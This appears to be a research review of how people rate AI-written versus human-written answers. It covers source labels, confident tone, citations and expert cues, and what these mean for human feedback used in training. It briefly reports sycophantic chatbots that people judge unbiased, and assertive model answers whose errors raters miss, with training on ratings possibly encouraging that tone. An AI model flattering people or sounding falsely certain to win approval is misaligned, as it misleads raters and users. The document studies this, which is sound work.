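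The meta-analyses also contradict each other about robots. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that people respond worst to robots. Robots matter little for rating text, but the contradiction suggests that such findings depend heavily on which studies an analysis includes.

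People can also see the same task differently depending on their role. MIT Sloan notes that a recruiter may see résumé screening as impersonal, while applicants see it as very personal. Raters are usually in the recruiter's position. They judge a medical answer that someone else will use, so they may care less about personal tailoring than a patient would. The aversion to AI that researchers find in patients could therefore be weaker or absent in raters.

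### Fact-checkers who earn equal trust

Even when people trust AI and humans equally on average, they may still care which one they are hearing from. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this by showing 291 US adults simulated social media posts that a fact-checker had flagged as false. The fact-checker, either an AI or a human, cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording or gave no explanation.

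McVerry (2026) reports in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that people trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally overall. Participants trusted AI more because they thought it was objective and precise, but this was offset by their belief that it lacked human judgment. They considered AI better at spotting telltale signs in the wording of a post and humans better at comparing evidence from several sources. Liao and colleagues found that the belief that AI lacks human judgment was more likely to come up when the fact-checker relied on evidence. An AI that supports its answer with evidence could therefore remind some readers of that belief.

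With about 145 people per source, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 0.33 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed an aversion as large as the average in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis. The study's more useful result is that two opposing beliefs can produce an average near zero.

In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) report an experiment with 480 people. AI fact-checks evoked the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective, more strongly than human fact-checks did, yet people rated the AI ones lower in quality. That belief is evidently not enough to make people trust AI more than a person by default.

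Trust in AI may also depend on who the raters are. In two large online experiments, in the US and the UK, AI fact-checkers generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026). *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. A rating team's default trust in AI could therefore depend on whom the company happened to hire.

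### When the AI contradicts the rater

Default trust probably also depends on whether the answer agrees with what the rater already thinks. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports three experiments in which participants viewed flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People seem to apply the machine heuristic, which treats machines as objective, only when the machine agrees with them.

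The reaction to errors that Dietvorst and colleagues found could make this worse. A rater without an answer key can only recognize an error by comparing the answer with what they believe. If that belief is wrong, a correct answer looks like a mistake. Someone who remembers Jupiter as the planet with the most moons may mark "Saturn" as incorrect and then trust the AI less on the next question. They may also approve "Jupiter" and take it as a sign that the AI is reliable.

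If so, raters would be especially likely to approve wrong answers that repeat popular misconceptions. But the chatbot experiments compare agreeable AI with disagreeable AI, and people also tend to think that humans who disagree with them are biased. To show that disagreement changes default trust, a researcher would have to find that it lowers trust in an AI more, or less, than it lowers trust in a person who gives the same answer.

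### Predictions for five kinds of answer

The table's predictions for the kinds of answer that raters commonly see are first guesses. All of them are inferred from the two conditions of Qin and colleagues, who did not study raters of language models.

| Kind of answer | Do raters see AI as more capable? | Does it need personal tailoring? | Inferred default trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Probably | No | Positive |
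| Code | Probably, if they don't program themselves | Rarely | Positive for non-programmers, near zero or negative for experts |
| Factual lookup | Probably for recall, less so for weighing sources | No | Slightly positive |
| Medical advice | Perhaps not, if they compare it with a doctor | Usually | Negative |
| Personal advice | Probably not | Yes | Negative |

The comparison in the second column depends on which person the rater has in mind, so a prediction about default trust is incomplete unless it specifies the human author. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies seemed more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Likewise, a rater might trust an AI's medical advice less than a doctor's but more than an anonymous forum poster's.

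We can infer fairly safely that people trust AI more than a person with arithmetic, because many people think of algorithms as mathematics. This trust may not affect many verdicts, though, because a rater can check a short sum with a calculator. It should matter mainly in long calculations that nobody wants to repeat.

The prediction is less certain for code. Experienced programmers may not think AI is more capable and may stick to their own view, like the professional forecasters who made little use of advice. They can also run the code and see it fail, which should lower their trust in later answers. The inferred trust in AI therefore applies mainly to raters who cannot program, who are also the least able to catch a mistake.

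For factual lookup, the fact-checking studies are a reason to predict a smaller difference between trust in AI and trust in a person. Raters may believe that an AI remembers more facts than any person but doubt that it can weigh conflicting sources. If so, they should trust it more on the number of Saturn's moons than on a disputed historical event.

Some medical questions are about facts, such as the usual dose of a common painkiller, and raters will probably treat these like any other lookup. Others depend on the patient, such as whether a particular person should stop taking the painkiller. For these, we can infer that raters would trust AI less than a person, but the inference is weak because the rater is not the patient.

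Neither condition holds for personal advice, so the prediction is that people trust AI clearly less than a person. But the people who discussed a charitable donation with ChatGPT rated it as more trustworthy than human advisers. This doesn't refute the prediction, because they may have liked what the AI wrote while still marking it down for its source. Only experiments that put different source labels on identical text can separate the effect of the source from the effect of the text.

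## Separating the effect of the AI label from the effect of the text

Researchers put different source labels on the same advice long before chatbots existed. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) studied how 84 people judged advice attributed to either a human adviser or an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. Participants thought the expert systems were more objective and rational, although both sources gave the same arguments.

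This is essentially the belief that Sundar named the machine heuristic ten years later. However, an expert system was a specialized tool, whereas a chatbot answers questions on any subject in fluent prose. Dijkstra and colleagues also found that participants thought a problem was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and written as if-then rules. The effect of a label may therefore depend on the text it is attached to.

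### Crossing the writer with the label

Suppose people trust a chatbot's answers more than a person's when each answer carries its true label. The answers differ in both text and label, so the comparison shows only the combined effect. Showing one text under both labels measures the effect of the label but not that of the text. To measure both, a researcher can collect answers from a person and an AI, then show each answer under both labels. The difference in average trust between the two labels is the label effect, and the difference between the two writers is the text effect. The subtraction used for the moons table then shows whether the two effects reinforce each other.

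Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied this design to health questions such as "What are the symptoms of burns?" They took answers by certified professionals from a public dataset and had GPT-4 write others of similar length. Participants didn't know that some labels were false. They responded to 13 statements about each answer, which gave a trust score from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores in an online survey and a laboratory study.

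| Who wrote the answer | Source label | Survey (142 people) | Laboratory (40 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health professional | Human professional | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| Health professional | AI | 3.76 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4 | Human professional | 4.07 | 3.92 |
| GPT-4 | AI | 3.87 | 3.78 |

In the laboratory, people trusted GPT-4's text more than the professionals' (3.85 against 3.62, averaged over the labels), but they trusted answers labelled AI less than those labelled human (3.67 against 3.80). The survey showed the same pattern for GPT-4's text and the professionals' (3.97 against 3.89) and for the AI and human labels (3.82 against 4.04). The joint effect of writer and label was close to zero. Sun and colleagues tested it in the laboratory, where it was 0.03 points and not statistically significant.

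In both the survey and the laboratory study, the AI label lowered trust and GPT-4's text raised it, but the relative size of the two effects differed. Comparing only the correctly labelled answers could therefore have suggested aversion to AI in the survey, where the professionals' answers scored higher than GPT-4's (4.01 against 3.87), and appreciation of AI in the laboratory, where they scored lower (3.67 against 3.78). The difference perhaps arose because each survey participant saw both labels but read answers only from GPT-4 or only from the professionals, whereas laboratory participants could compare the two.

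These results are limited evidence of how people judge wrong answers. Two researchers had checked GPT-4's answers against the professionals' and kept only those they agreed were suitable, so there were few errors to approve, if any. The 13 statements covered whether the information was reliable and objective, and whether it was well structured and easy to read. Some survey participants said that AI explains things in simpler words, so its advantage may come partly from clarity. The human label also named professionals, so the difference between the labels includes the effect of a credential. An anonymous human author might have had less of an advantage over AI, or none.

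### Flawed arguments under five labels

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) kept the texts the same and varied the label. In their study, 505 people in the United States each read 32 comments on news stories and rated the logical accuracy of each comment from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalization or a false choice between two options.

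Before starting, each participant read that all the comments were by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or read nothing about the source. People had in fact written all the comments with AI assistance. About 100 participants saw each version of the instructions.

| What participants read about the source | Sound comments | Flawed comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
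| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| Nothing | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |

The label barely affected ratings of sound comments, but flawed comments scored 0.82 points higher when participants thought a human, rather than an AI, had written them. Participants also cared who was named first in the two mixed labels. They took "human with AI assistance" to mean that an AI had polished a person's ideas, and they were about as lenient as when they thought no AI was involved. They took "AI with human assistance" to mean that a person had only checked or guided the AI.

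Participants became worse at distinguishing good reasoning from bad when they saw the human label. The ratings of sound comments didn't rise, as they should have if the label had simply made people more generous, since at about 3.8 they had plenty of room to. Nahar and colleagues suggest that participants read less carefully. Those who saw one of the two labels that put the human first took about 25 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for the others. Another possibility is that people read a human's opinion charitably and supply the missing steps of the argument themselves. This would also raise the ratings of flawed comments more than those of sound ones, which have no missing steps.

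Participants were also about equally confident in their ratings under all the labels. Raters whose judgment has suffered in this way may therefore feel just as confident as before, and asking them how confident they are would not reveal the problem.

### Why this counts against a simple machine heuristic

People rated flawed comments as less logical with the AI label than with the human label, the opposite of what would be expected if they presumed that whatever a machine produces is objective and accurate. Compared with no label, the AI label raised the rating by 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.30, so the AI label may have raised ratings slightly, but even the upper limit is less than a third of the 0.95 points that the human label added.

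At the end, participants rated how much they trusted the commenter. The average was 3.69 for the human, 2.93 for the AI, and 2.83 when participants had read nothing about the source. These results look like extra trust in humans rather than aversion to AI, because participants trusted the AI no less than an unnamed source.

A more careful version of the theory could accommodate these results. Sundar required a heuristic to fit the task, and readers may not think that machines are especially competent at giving opinions on the news. Favorable and unfavorable beliefs about AI could also have cancelled out, as they seemed to do in the study of fact-checkers. But this version predicts that AI authorship will lead raters to approve more wrong answers only on tasks where they think machines excel, and the experiment did not include any such tasks.

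Compared with no label, the human label raised participants' rating of flawed comments by nearly a full point. This is puzzling because people would normally assume that other readers wrote the comments under a news story, so they should have learned little from the label. Perhaps people now suspect AI wherever no author is named, or perhaps they take the human label as an assurance of quality. When participants ranked the five kinds of source by preference, 461 of the 505 put undisclosed sources last, although people who knew nothing about the source were the best at separating sound comments from flawed ones.

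An effect this large and selective needs replication before anyone relies on its size. Participants had also read an introduction to errors in reasoning and were looking for them. That is a rather different task from checking a fact, such as how many moons Saturn has, because a comment can be logically sound but factually wrong.

Two of the eight kinds of fallacy used an authority cue in place of an argument. One treated a claim as true because an expert had made it, and the other because most people believed it. Participants did not find either especially convincing. They rated appeals to the majority among the least convincing fallacies, and found a false choice between two options more convincing than either authority cue. This doesn't show that authority cues have little effect on raters, because someone who is looking for fallacies has been warned about this kind of argument.

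### How language models reacted to the labels

Developers can also use language models as raters in training. Nahar and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same comments, instructions and scales as the human raters. Replacing the AI label with the human label raised the rating of flawed comments by 0.25 points for GPT-5.2, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.04 for Claude, compared with 0.82 for people. No difference between labels was statistically significant for any model. Asking the models to reason step by step or to act as experts in logic hardly changed these results, and the labels had about as little effect on two smaller open-weight models.

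All three models rated sound comments between 0.21 and 0.33 points lower under the AI label than under the human label. No single comparison was significant, but the label had a small, significant effect across all the models' ratings combined. If this tendency is real, the AI label slightly lowers ratings of good reasoning at least as much as bad.

Although labels did not affect the models' ratings, people who saw no label were better than the models at telling sound comments from flawed ones. They rated sound comments 1.47 points above flawed ones, compared with 1.34 for Gemini, 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.74 for Claude. People did worse than the models only when they thought a human had written the comments, alone or with AI assistance. In this task, withholding the source label from human raters would have worked better than replacing them with any of the three models.

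### News stories with an AI byline

Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, found much weaker label effects in an experiment on automated news. The 820 participants read a news story attributed to either a human or an AI, and some also received directions that drew their attention to the author. The story was about either a polarizing issue or a mainly data-based topic, such as the weather, where readers have little reason to worry about bias.

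The label had no significant effect on 9 of the 11 outcomes. On the other two, readers rated news attributed to a human author as more authentic and more trustworthy. If the label had no real effect on any outcome and the outcomes were independent, at least two would still reach significance about 10% of the time, so these two results are weak evidence of an effect. The nine nonsignificant results are more informative because, with 820 people, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations on any one outcome, roughly the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found in their meta-analysis.

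Earlier experiments on automated news had produced conflicting results. Waddell points out that some of them never told readers that a program had written the story. Those experiments could measure only the effect of the text, yet researchers have often treated them as measuring the same thing as tests of the label. Others did not report checking whether readers remembered the author, so those that found no effect may have done so because readers never noticed the byline. Waddell also notes that in Sundar and Nass's experiment, the computer had an advantage over editors in quality but not in credibility.

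None of these three recent experiments found a general advantage for the AI label. Their results may differ from the 1998 result because people have since had years to see AI make mistakes. The questions researchers asked may also explain the difference, since the 1998 finding concerned objectivity, not trust.

### Texts that gain credibility from rewriting

The text itself can earn trust under any label, as GPT-4's answers did in the health studies. In a more extreme example, Ghafouri and Ferrara (*Lost Before Translation*, 2026) passed texts through chains of 100 rewrites by Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, the model received only the previous version and an instruction to pass on the important parts. People read either the original or the final version. Those who read the final version found it more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts.

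One of the originals was a 195-word news story about library renovations. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in it, and about 9 survived in a final version of about 50 words. The name of the town always survived. Percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" were among the first to disappear, typically within a few rewrites. The rewriting removed some authority cues, such as survey results and quotations from named officials. The gain in credibility across the experiments therefore probably didn't come from added expert backing.

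Nor did it come simply from greater certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara also rewrote ten versions of a text on artificial sweeteners that ranged from very hesitant to absolutely certain. The hesitant ones became more certain and the overconfident ones less so, until all ten were close to the same moderate level. Readers may simply find this even, tidy manner credible. (Experiments that vary tone or citations alone are a better test of what each contributes.)

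Few answers are rewritten 100 times before a rater sees them, but the library story lost most of its details within the first 20 rewrites, and hedges disappeared even faster. This loss could make errors harder for raters to catch, because a vague answer has fewer details to check. The answer may also seem more credible. If readers of the two versions held the same belief about who wrote them, the gain in credibility came entirely from the text and would appear in ordinary rating data, where all the answers come from AI.

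### Financial advice in three styles

People do not always rate AI-written text higher. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, had 285 people rate advice on problems such as paying off debt. Expert-style advice scored higher than AI-style advice on 9 of 10 measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The exception was whether the advice acknowledged risks.

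Kapadia and colleagues started from the same facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation and used fixed rules to create versions in three styles, rather than having experts and an AI assistant each supply their own advice. The AI style was impersonal and analytical, with conditional recommendations. The expert style used a restrained, professional first person and tied the decision to general principles. The third style was chatty, like an online forum, with personal anecdotes. The result therefore shows that people prefer one way of presenting the same advice to another, and a chatbot can use either. It doesn't show that they prefer experts' advice to a chatbot's.

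This probably explains why the result differs from those of the health studies, where GPT-4 and the professionals chose both the content and the wording. The AI style in the financial study was also based on a researcher's idea of how AI writes, which may be less appealing than how current models write.

Labels were not the main reason for the experts' advantage. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see correct labels, no labels or wrong labels. Among those who saw no labels, advice in the expert style still rated higher on 8 of the 10 measures. Correct labels made little difference. With its true label, advice in the AI style had slightly more favourable estimates on all ten measures than with no label, but only the difference in how well it fitted the person's situation was significant. Falsely labelling the same advice as coming from an expert or a forum raised its ratings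 for fit and overall quality by 0.42 standard deviations each.

For both the news comments and the financial advice, the AI label did about as well as no label, and labels that named a human source sometimes did better. An experiment that compares only "AI" and "human" labels can't distinguish a penalty for AI from a bonus for humans, so it needs a third group that sees no label.

### When readers doubt the label

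The design depends on readers believing what they are told about the source. Nahar and colleagues asked participants at the end which label they had seen, and 82% answered correctly. Repeating the analysis with only these people hardly changed the results. But participants could remember the label without believing it. Some who had read that a human wrote the comments suspected AI because the writing seemed too polished or generic. Others who had read that an AI wrote them thought the author was human because of the typos and emotional language. People may doubt even a true label, as many participants with a human adviser did in the donation study by Maier and colleagues.

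When some raters doubt a label, its measured effect is smaller than its effect on those who believe it. If 64% of raters believed their label, as in the donation study, and the rest ignored it, the measured effect of default trust on the bare answer in the moons table would be about 5 percentage points instead of 8. Detecting it would take about 1,100 judgments per group instead of 440. If the doubters instead assumed the opposite of their label, the measured effect would be about 2 points.

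A less obvious problem arises when the text reveals who wrote it, so that readers disbelieve mainly the false labels. Suppose that a human and an AI write equally good answers, and that readers take off 0.2 points for anything they believe an AI wrote. Suppose also that everyone believes the true labels, but only half of the readers believe the false ones. The human's text then scores 4.0 under the human label and 3.9 under the AI label, because only half of the readers take off the 0.2 points. The AI's text scores 3.9 under the human label, because half of the readers recognize it as an AI's and take off the points, and 3.8 under the AI label.

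The analysis would find a label effect of −0.1 and a text effect of −0.1, when the true values are −0.2 and 0. It would therefore attribute half of the label's effect to the text. Because the joint effect is zero, the researcher could not detect this error from the four averages. If some participants in the health studies recognized GPT-4's style and trusted the text less because of it, the studies would have underestimated both the penalty for the AI label and the advantage of GPT-4's text.

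Some participants may not believe the label, and excluding them from the analysis doesn't fully solve the problem. People who accept that a person wrote a polished, neatly structured answer may be more trusting in general than people who don't, so selecting participants by what they believed means the groups are no longer random. It is better to report the results for everyone and state separately how many believed each label on each kind of text.

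### What carries over to raters who know the source

Raters who judge model outputs usually know that an AI wrote every answer, so they most resemble the participants who saw the AI label on every comment. Those participants rated flawed comments about the same as people who saw no label, which suggests that knowing an AI wrote the comments did not make them much more lenient. For opinions, news and health information, these experiments give little reason to think that default trust in AI is positive. None of them tested arithmetic or simple factual questions, where positive default trust is more plausible.

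The size of a label effect is harder to transfer to ordinary rating work. The effect is measured by comparing an AI with a particular human author, such as a health professional or an anonymous commenter, and raters usually have no such comparison to make. Participants also judged between 1 and 32 texts each, whereas a rater may judge thousands and form an opinion of the model from its past answers. Most measures were scores for trust or quality, and a small change in such a score changes a verdict of correct or incorrect only when the rater was nearly undecided.

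The effects of the text carry over more directly to rating. Every answer a rater sees has the same source, but some are clearer, tidier or vaguer than others, and these differences can influence both absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons. The health studies found that the label's effect did not depend on who had written the text, but it could still depend on whether the text cites an authority such as NASA.

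Researchers can avoid doubt about the labels by testing raters on short answers. A person and a model may both give the wrong answer "Jupiter", so a researcher can collect it from both and truthfully attribute it to either. Longer answers will rarely match word for word. A researcher who uses them could mix in some that people really wrote, so that raters have reason to take a human label seriously, and ask raters at the end who they think wrote each answer.

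## Testing what expert claims, citations and a confident tone add

A rater who knows that an AI wrote every answer may still approve one wrong answer more readily than another because it cites NASA or sounds certain. People might find such cues more or less convincing from an AI than from a person. To test this, researchers have to vary both the source and the cue in the same experiment. If the cues work equally well whoever wrote the text, researchers can measure their effect on human-written answers and apply the results to AI answers.

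### A two-by-two test

One way to write this down is to treat the perceived quality of an answer, u, as a sum:

u = q + s + αc + βsc

Here q is the quality the rater finds when checking the answer, and s is default trust, which is zero for a human author. The value of c is 1 if the answer contains an authority cue and 0 if it doesn't. The cue adds α to u for a human-written answer and α + βs for an AI's answer, where β is the degree to which default trust changes the cue's effect. The rater approves the answer if u exceeds some threshold.

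A researcher can use the same layout as the moons table to test whether the two influences simply add together. The false approval rates below are again invented.

| What raters believe | Plain wrong answer | Wrong answer with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 30% | 40% |
| An AI wrote it | 38% | 48% if the effects add up, 60% if they strengthen each other |

From a baseline of 30%, the cue adds 10 percentage points for a human author, and default trust adds 8 to the plain answer. If the two effects are additive, raters will approve 30 + 10 + 8 = 48% of the AI's answers that contain the cue. If they approve 60%, the interaction between the effects adds 12 points.

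As with the moons table, the conclusion can depend on the scale. The log-odds of approval are the logarithm of the ratio of the approval rate to the rejection rate. If the effects add in log-odds, the last cell should be 49%, so 60% in this example is an interaction on either scale. At low rates, the two scales can disagree. Suppose raters approve 5% of plain answers from a person, 10% of a person's answers with the cue and 10% of plain answers from an AI. The expected approval rate for an AI's answers with the cue is 15% if the effects add in percentages and 19% if they add in log-odds. If the measured rate is 17%, the cue and default trust strengthen each other in percentages but weaken each other in log-odds.

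Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many wrong approvals end up in a dataset. Log-odds are probably closer to u, because they account for the limited room a rate has to move near 0% or 100%. Some interactions appear on both scales, such as when the cue raises approval of an AI's answers but doesn't change approval of a person's.

Detecting an interaction also takes a lot of data. With the rates in the table, a researcher needs about 500 independent judgments in each of the four cells for an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point interaction. A 5-point interaction would take about 2,900 per cell. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that the effects are additive.

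If default trust is zero, the formula's last term disappears, so the formula cannot describe raters who treat plain answers from both sources alike but doubt an AI's citations because language models sometimes invent them. The two-by-two test would still detect this pattern, since it compares the cue's effect under the two labels without assuming why it differs.

### How cues combine with content

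Predictions about cues come mainly from the heuristic-systematic model in social psychology. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) recount that it grew out of the question of whether people change their minds only by carefully scrutinizing arguments. In the model, people can change their minds through systematic processing, in which they examine the content, or through heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right.

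Chaiken (1980) found that people's involvement in an issue affects whether they rely more on the arguments or on the speaker. Five arguments from an unlikable speaker changed the opinions of highly involved participants slightly more than one argument from a likable speaker did. Among participants with little involvement, the likable speaker with one argument was significantly more persuasive. Macmillan's textbook figure *Systematic and Heuristic Persuasion* shows a similar result for expertise, from a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman. Students with a reason to analyze the arguments responded to their strength, regardless of whether the speaker was a Princeton professor or a high school student. Students without such a reason followed the professor, whether the arguments were strong or weak.

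The experiment in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) added ambiguous messages. When the task seemed unimportant, the source's credibility alone determined people's attitudes. When the task was important and a clear message contradicted what the source's credibility suggested, only the content affected their attitudes. But when the message was ambiguous, credibility could also bias how people interpreted it, even when they read carefully.

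The model allows three outcomes for a rater. The cue may add to the content, so that the rater finds an already plausible answer slightly more convincing when it includes "NASA astronomers agree". It may change how the rater interprets ambiguous content, for instance by making a vague sentence about a disputed historical event seem like a fair summary of the evidence. Or careful reading may override the cue, as when a rater looks up the number of moons and finds that Saturn has by far the most.

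α is therefore unlikely to be a fixed number. It should be close to zero when a quick check can show whether an answer is right, and larger when checking is slow or inconclusive. A cue that affects how raters read the answer also changes q, so the effects of content and cue are no longer separate terms. Researchers should therefore run the two-by-two test on both easy and hard questions, because an average across them might not describe either kind.

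The model is less helpful about β because it describes how a heuristic combines with content, while default trust and an authority cue may both be heuristics. Finding out whether one strengthens or weakens the other would require an experiment.

### A confident tone

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave early evidence that tone affects how many errors raters find. The researchers had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound assertive, cautious, simple or complex, and the models wrote a fifth set of answers without any such instruction. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers for errors themselves.

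| Style the model was told to use | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Among these three styles, the researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, but crowdworkers marked the fewest there. Even if every error they marked was real, the crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the wrong assertive answers, 21% of the wrong answers written without a style instruction, and 57% of the wrong cautious answers. The researchers told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they received £0.60 per pair of answers and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Under these conditions, they could easily have relied on an answer's tone instead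 of searching.

These figures are imprecise because the 300 answers covered five styles. Each rate comes from about 60 answers or fewer, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The instructions also changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% of them were refusals, which Hosking and colleagues left out of the comparison. The study shows that raters missed more errors in assertive answers, but assertiveness may not explain all of the difference.

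Impressive vocabulary did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.4% of the complex answers, compared with the 18.6% in which the researchers found them, and in 5.1% of the simple answers, compared with the researchers' 25.0%.

Raters also gave assertive answers higher scores for overall quality (r = 0.68), although better answers may just sound more assured. Llama 2, the only model in the comparison trained with on-policy RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same quality score. Training on ratings may therefore encourage an assertive tone, but the models also differed in many other ways.

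A later experiment, reported in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), isolated tone more cleanly by showing participants only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Bilingual speakers read difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. They never saw the AI's answer, so its content couldn't influence them. In every language tested, people relied on confident openings often enough to put them at high risk of accepting wrong answers. When prompted to express its certainty, GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of the answers it worded most confidently, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin.

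How much a hedge reduces reliance on an answer depends on the language. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English translation, presumably because hedging is common in everyday Japanese and conveys less doubt. A company that recruits raters in several languages can't assume that "I think" makes them all equally cautious.

Rathi and colleagues also report that people tend to rely on plain answers, which express neither certainty nor doubt, even more than on emphatic ones. This complicates the choice of a baseline. The bare answer "Jupiter" already sounds confident, so adding "definitely" may not make it more convincing and may even make it slightly suspicious. A researcher who compares only plain and emphatic answers might conclude that tone doesn't matter and miss the larger difference between plain and hedged answers, so it is better to include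 all three.

It also helps to check that the versions differ in how certain they sound, because people's judgments of certainty vary considerably. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), 129 people compared the certainty of pairs of texts, and the average person's judgments had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the consensus. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.47. A researcher could use such a model to screen many versions cheaply, then have a smaller group of people confirm the difference.

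### Citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and a program cut them to at most three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one or five. For some, the citations were web pages that a search engine had returned for the text of the answer, and for others they were random links from earlier participants' questions. The program attached the links after GPT-4 had written the answer, so the citations could not affect the wording.

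On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant. Even the increase from none to five was less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

In a regression that controlled for participants' backgrounds, citations raised trust by 0.394 points, but random citations raised it by 0.268 points less, or only 0.126. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. The evidence for this is weak, since 0.126 is only slightly larger than its likely standard error. Their analysis also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

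Participants hovered over a citation, which revealed its web address, in only about 10% of the answers that had one (193 of 1,976). When they did this with random citations, average trust was 7.55, no higher than without citations. Participants who checked citations gave lower trust ratings in general, but people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it, so checking may not have caused the lower trust.

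The experiment shows that citations raise trust in a mixture of answers, most of them probably correct. It did not record which answers were wrong, so it gives no false approval rate.

Votes between pairs of answers show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing two AI systems with web search. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength and uses the difference between two strengths as the log-odds that one system wins. They added features of the answers to the model, such as length and number of citations. For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it.

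Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as ones that supported the answer's claims. The coefficients were 0.27 and 0.29, respectively. For either type, an advantage of one unit on the study's normalized scale would raise an answer's chance of winning against an otherwise equal rival from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect.

This is a correlation, and answers with many citations may differ in other ways that voters like. A true claim can also have an irrelevant citation, so a vote for the answer is not necessarily a mistake. Voters knew that both answers came from an AI, so the coefficients correspond to α + βs and can't show whether the same citations would have helped a human author as much.

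With the number of citations held constant, answers that linked to technology sites, community blogs and social media tended to get more votes, and those that linked to Wikipedia tended to get fewer. Voters were therefore not simply rewarding the most authoritative source. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for news.

A citation can also help a rater who opens it spot an error. In the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers and increased it on correct ones. The researchers expected no such benefit from junk sources or broken links. This result is compatible with the other two studies, because a genuine source works as an authority cue for people who don't open it but lowers q for people who open it and see that the answer is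 wrong.

Whether a citation raises or lowers approval of wrong answers can depend on how many raters open the source. In the invented rates from the two-by-two table, raters approve 38% of the AI's plain wrong answers and 48% of those with a citation. Suppose that raters who open the source discover the error and approve only 5%, while the rest still approve 48%. If 10% of raters open it, the overall rate is 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 5 = 43.7%, which is still higher than the 38% without a citation. The citation lowers approval only if more than about 23% of raters open the source.

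### Expert claims and stated reliability

There is little direct evidence on the effect of a phrase such as "NASA astronomers agree". In Nahar and colleagues' study of news comments, participants were relatively confident when they marked down appeals to the majority, but they had been warned about fallacies.

The evidence is better on statements about how reliable the source is. Allan, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI*, showed people pictures of household scenes and asked about details, such as whether the bathroom window was open. Before answering, participants saw a suggestion that they thought came from either an image-recognition AI or another person. The researchers measured conformity by how much more often participants answered correctly after a correct suggestion than after a wrong one.

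In the first experiment, 100 participants read that their partner was right in either six or eight out of ten cases, though the suggestions were actually right half the time. Participants conformed more when the stated accuracy was higher, and this made about the same difference for the AI as for the person (p = 0.90 for the interaction). They also considered their own memory less reliable when comparing it with the AI's than with a human partner's, even though both partners were equally accurate.

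In a second experiment with another 100 people, each suggestion had a label. "Very likely" meant nearly 100% accurate, "likely" about 75% and "as likely as not" 50%. Participants followed suggestions more when they had one of the two higher labels, although half the suggestions at every level were wrong. Whether the source was an AI or a person again made no detectable difference.

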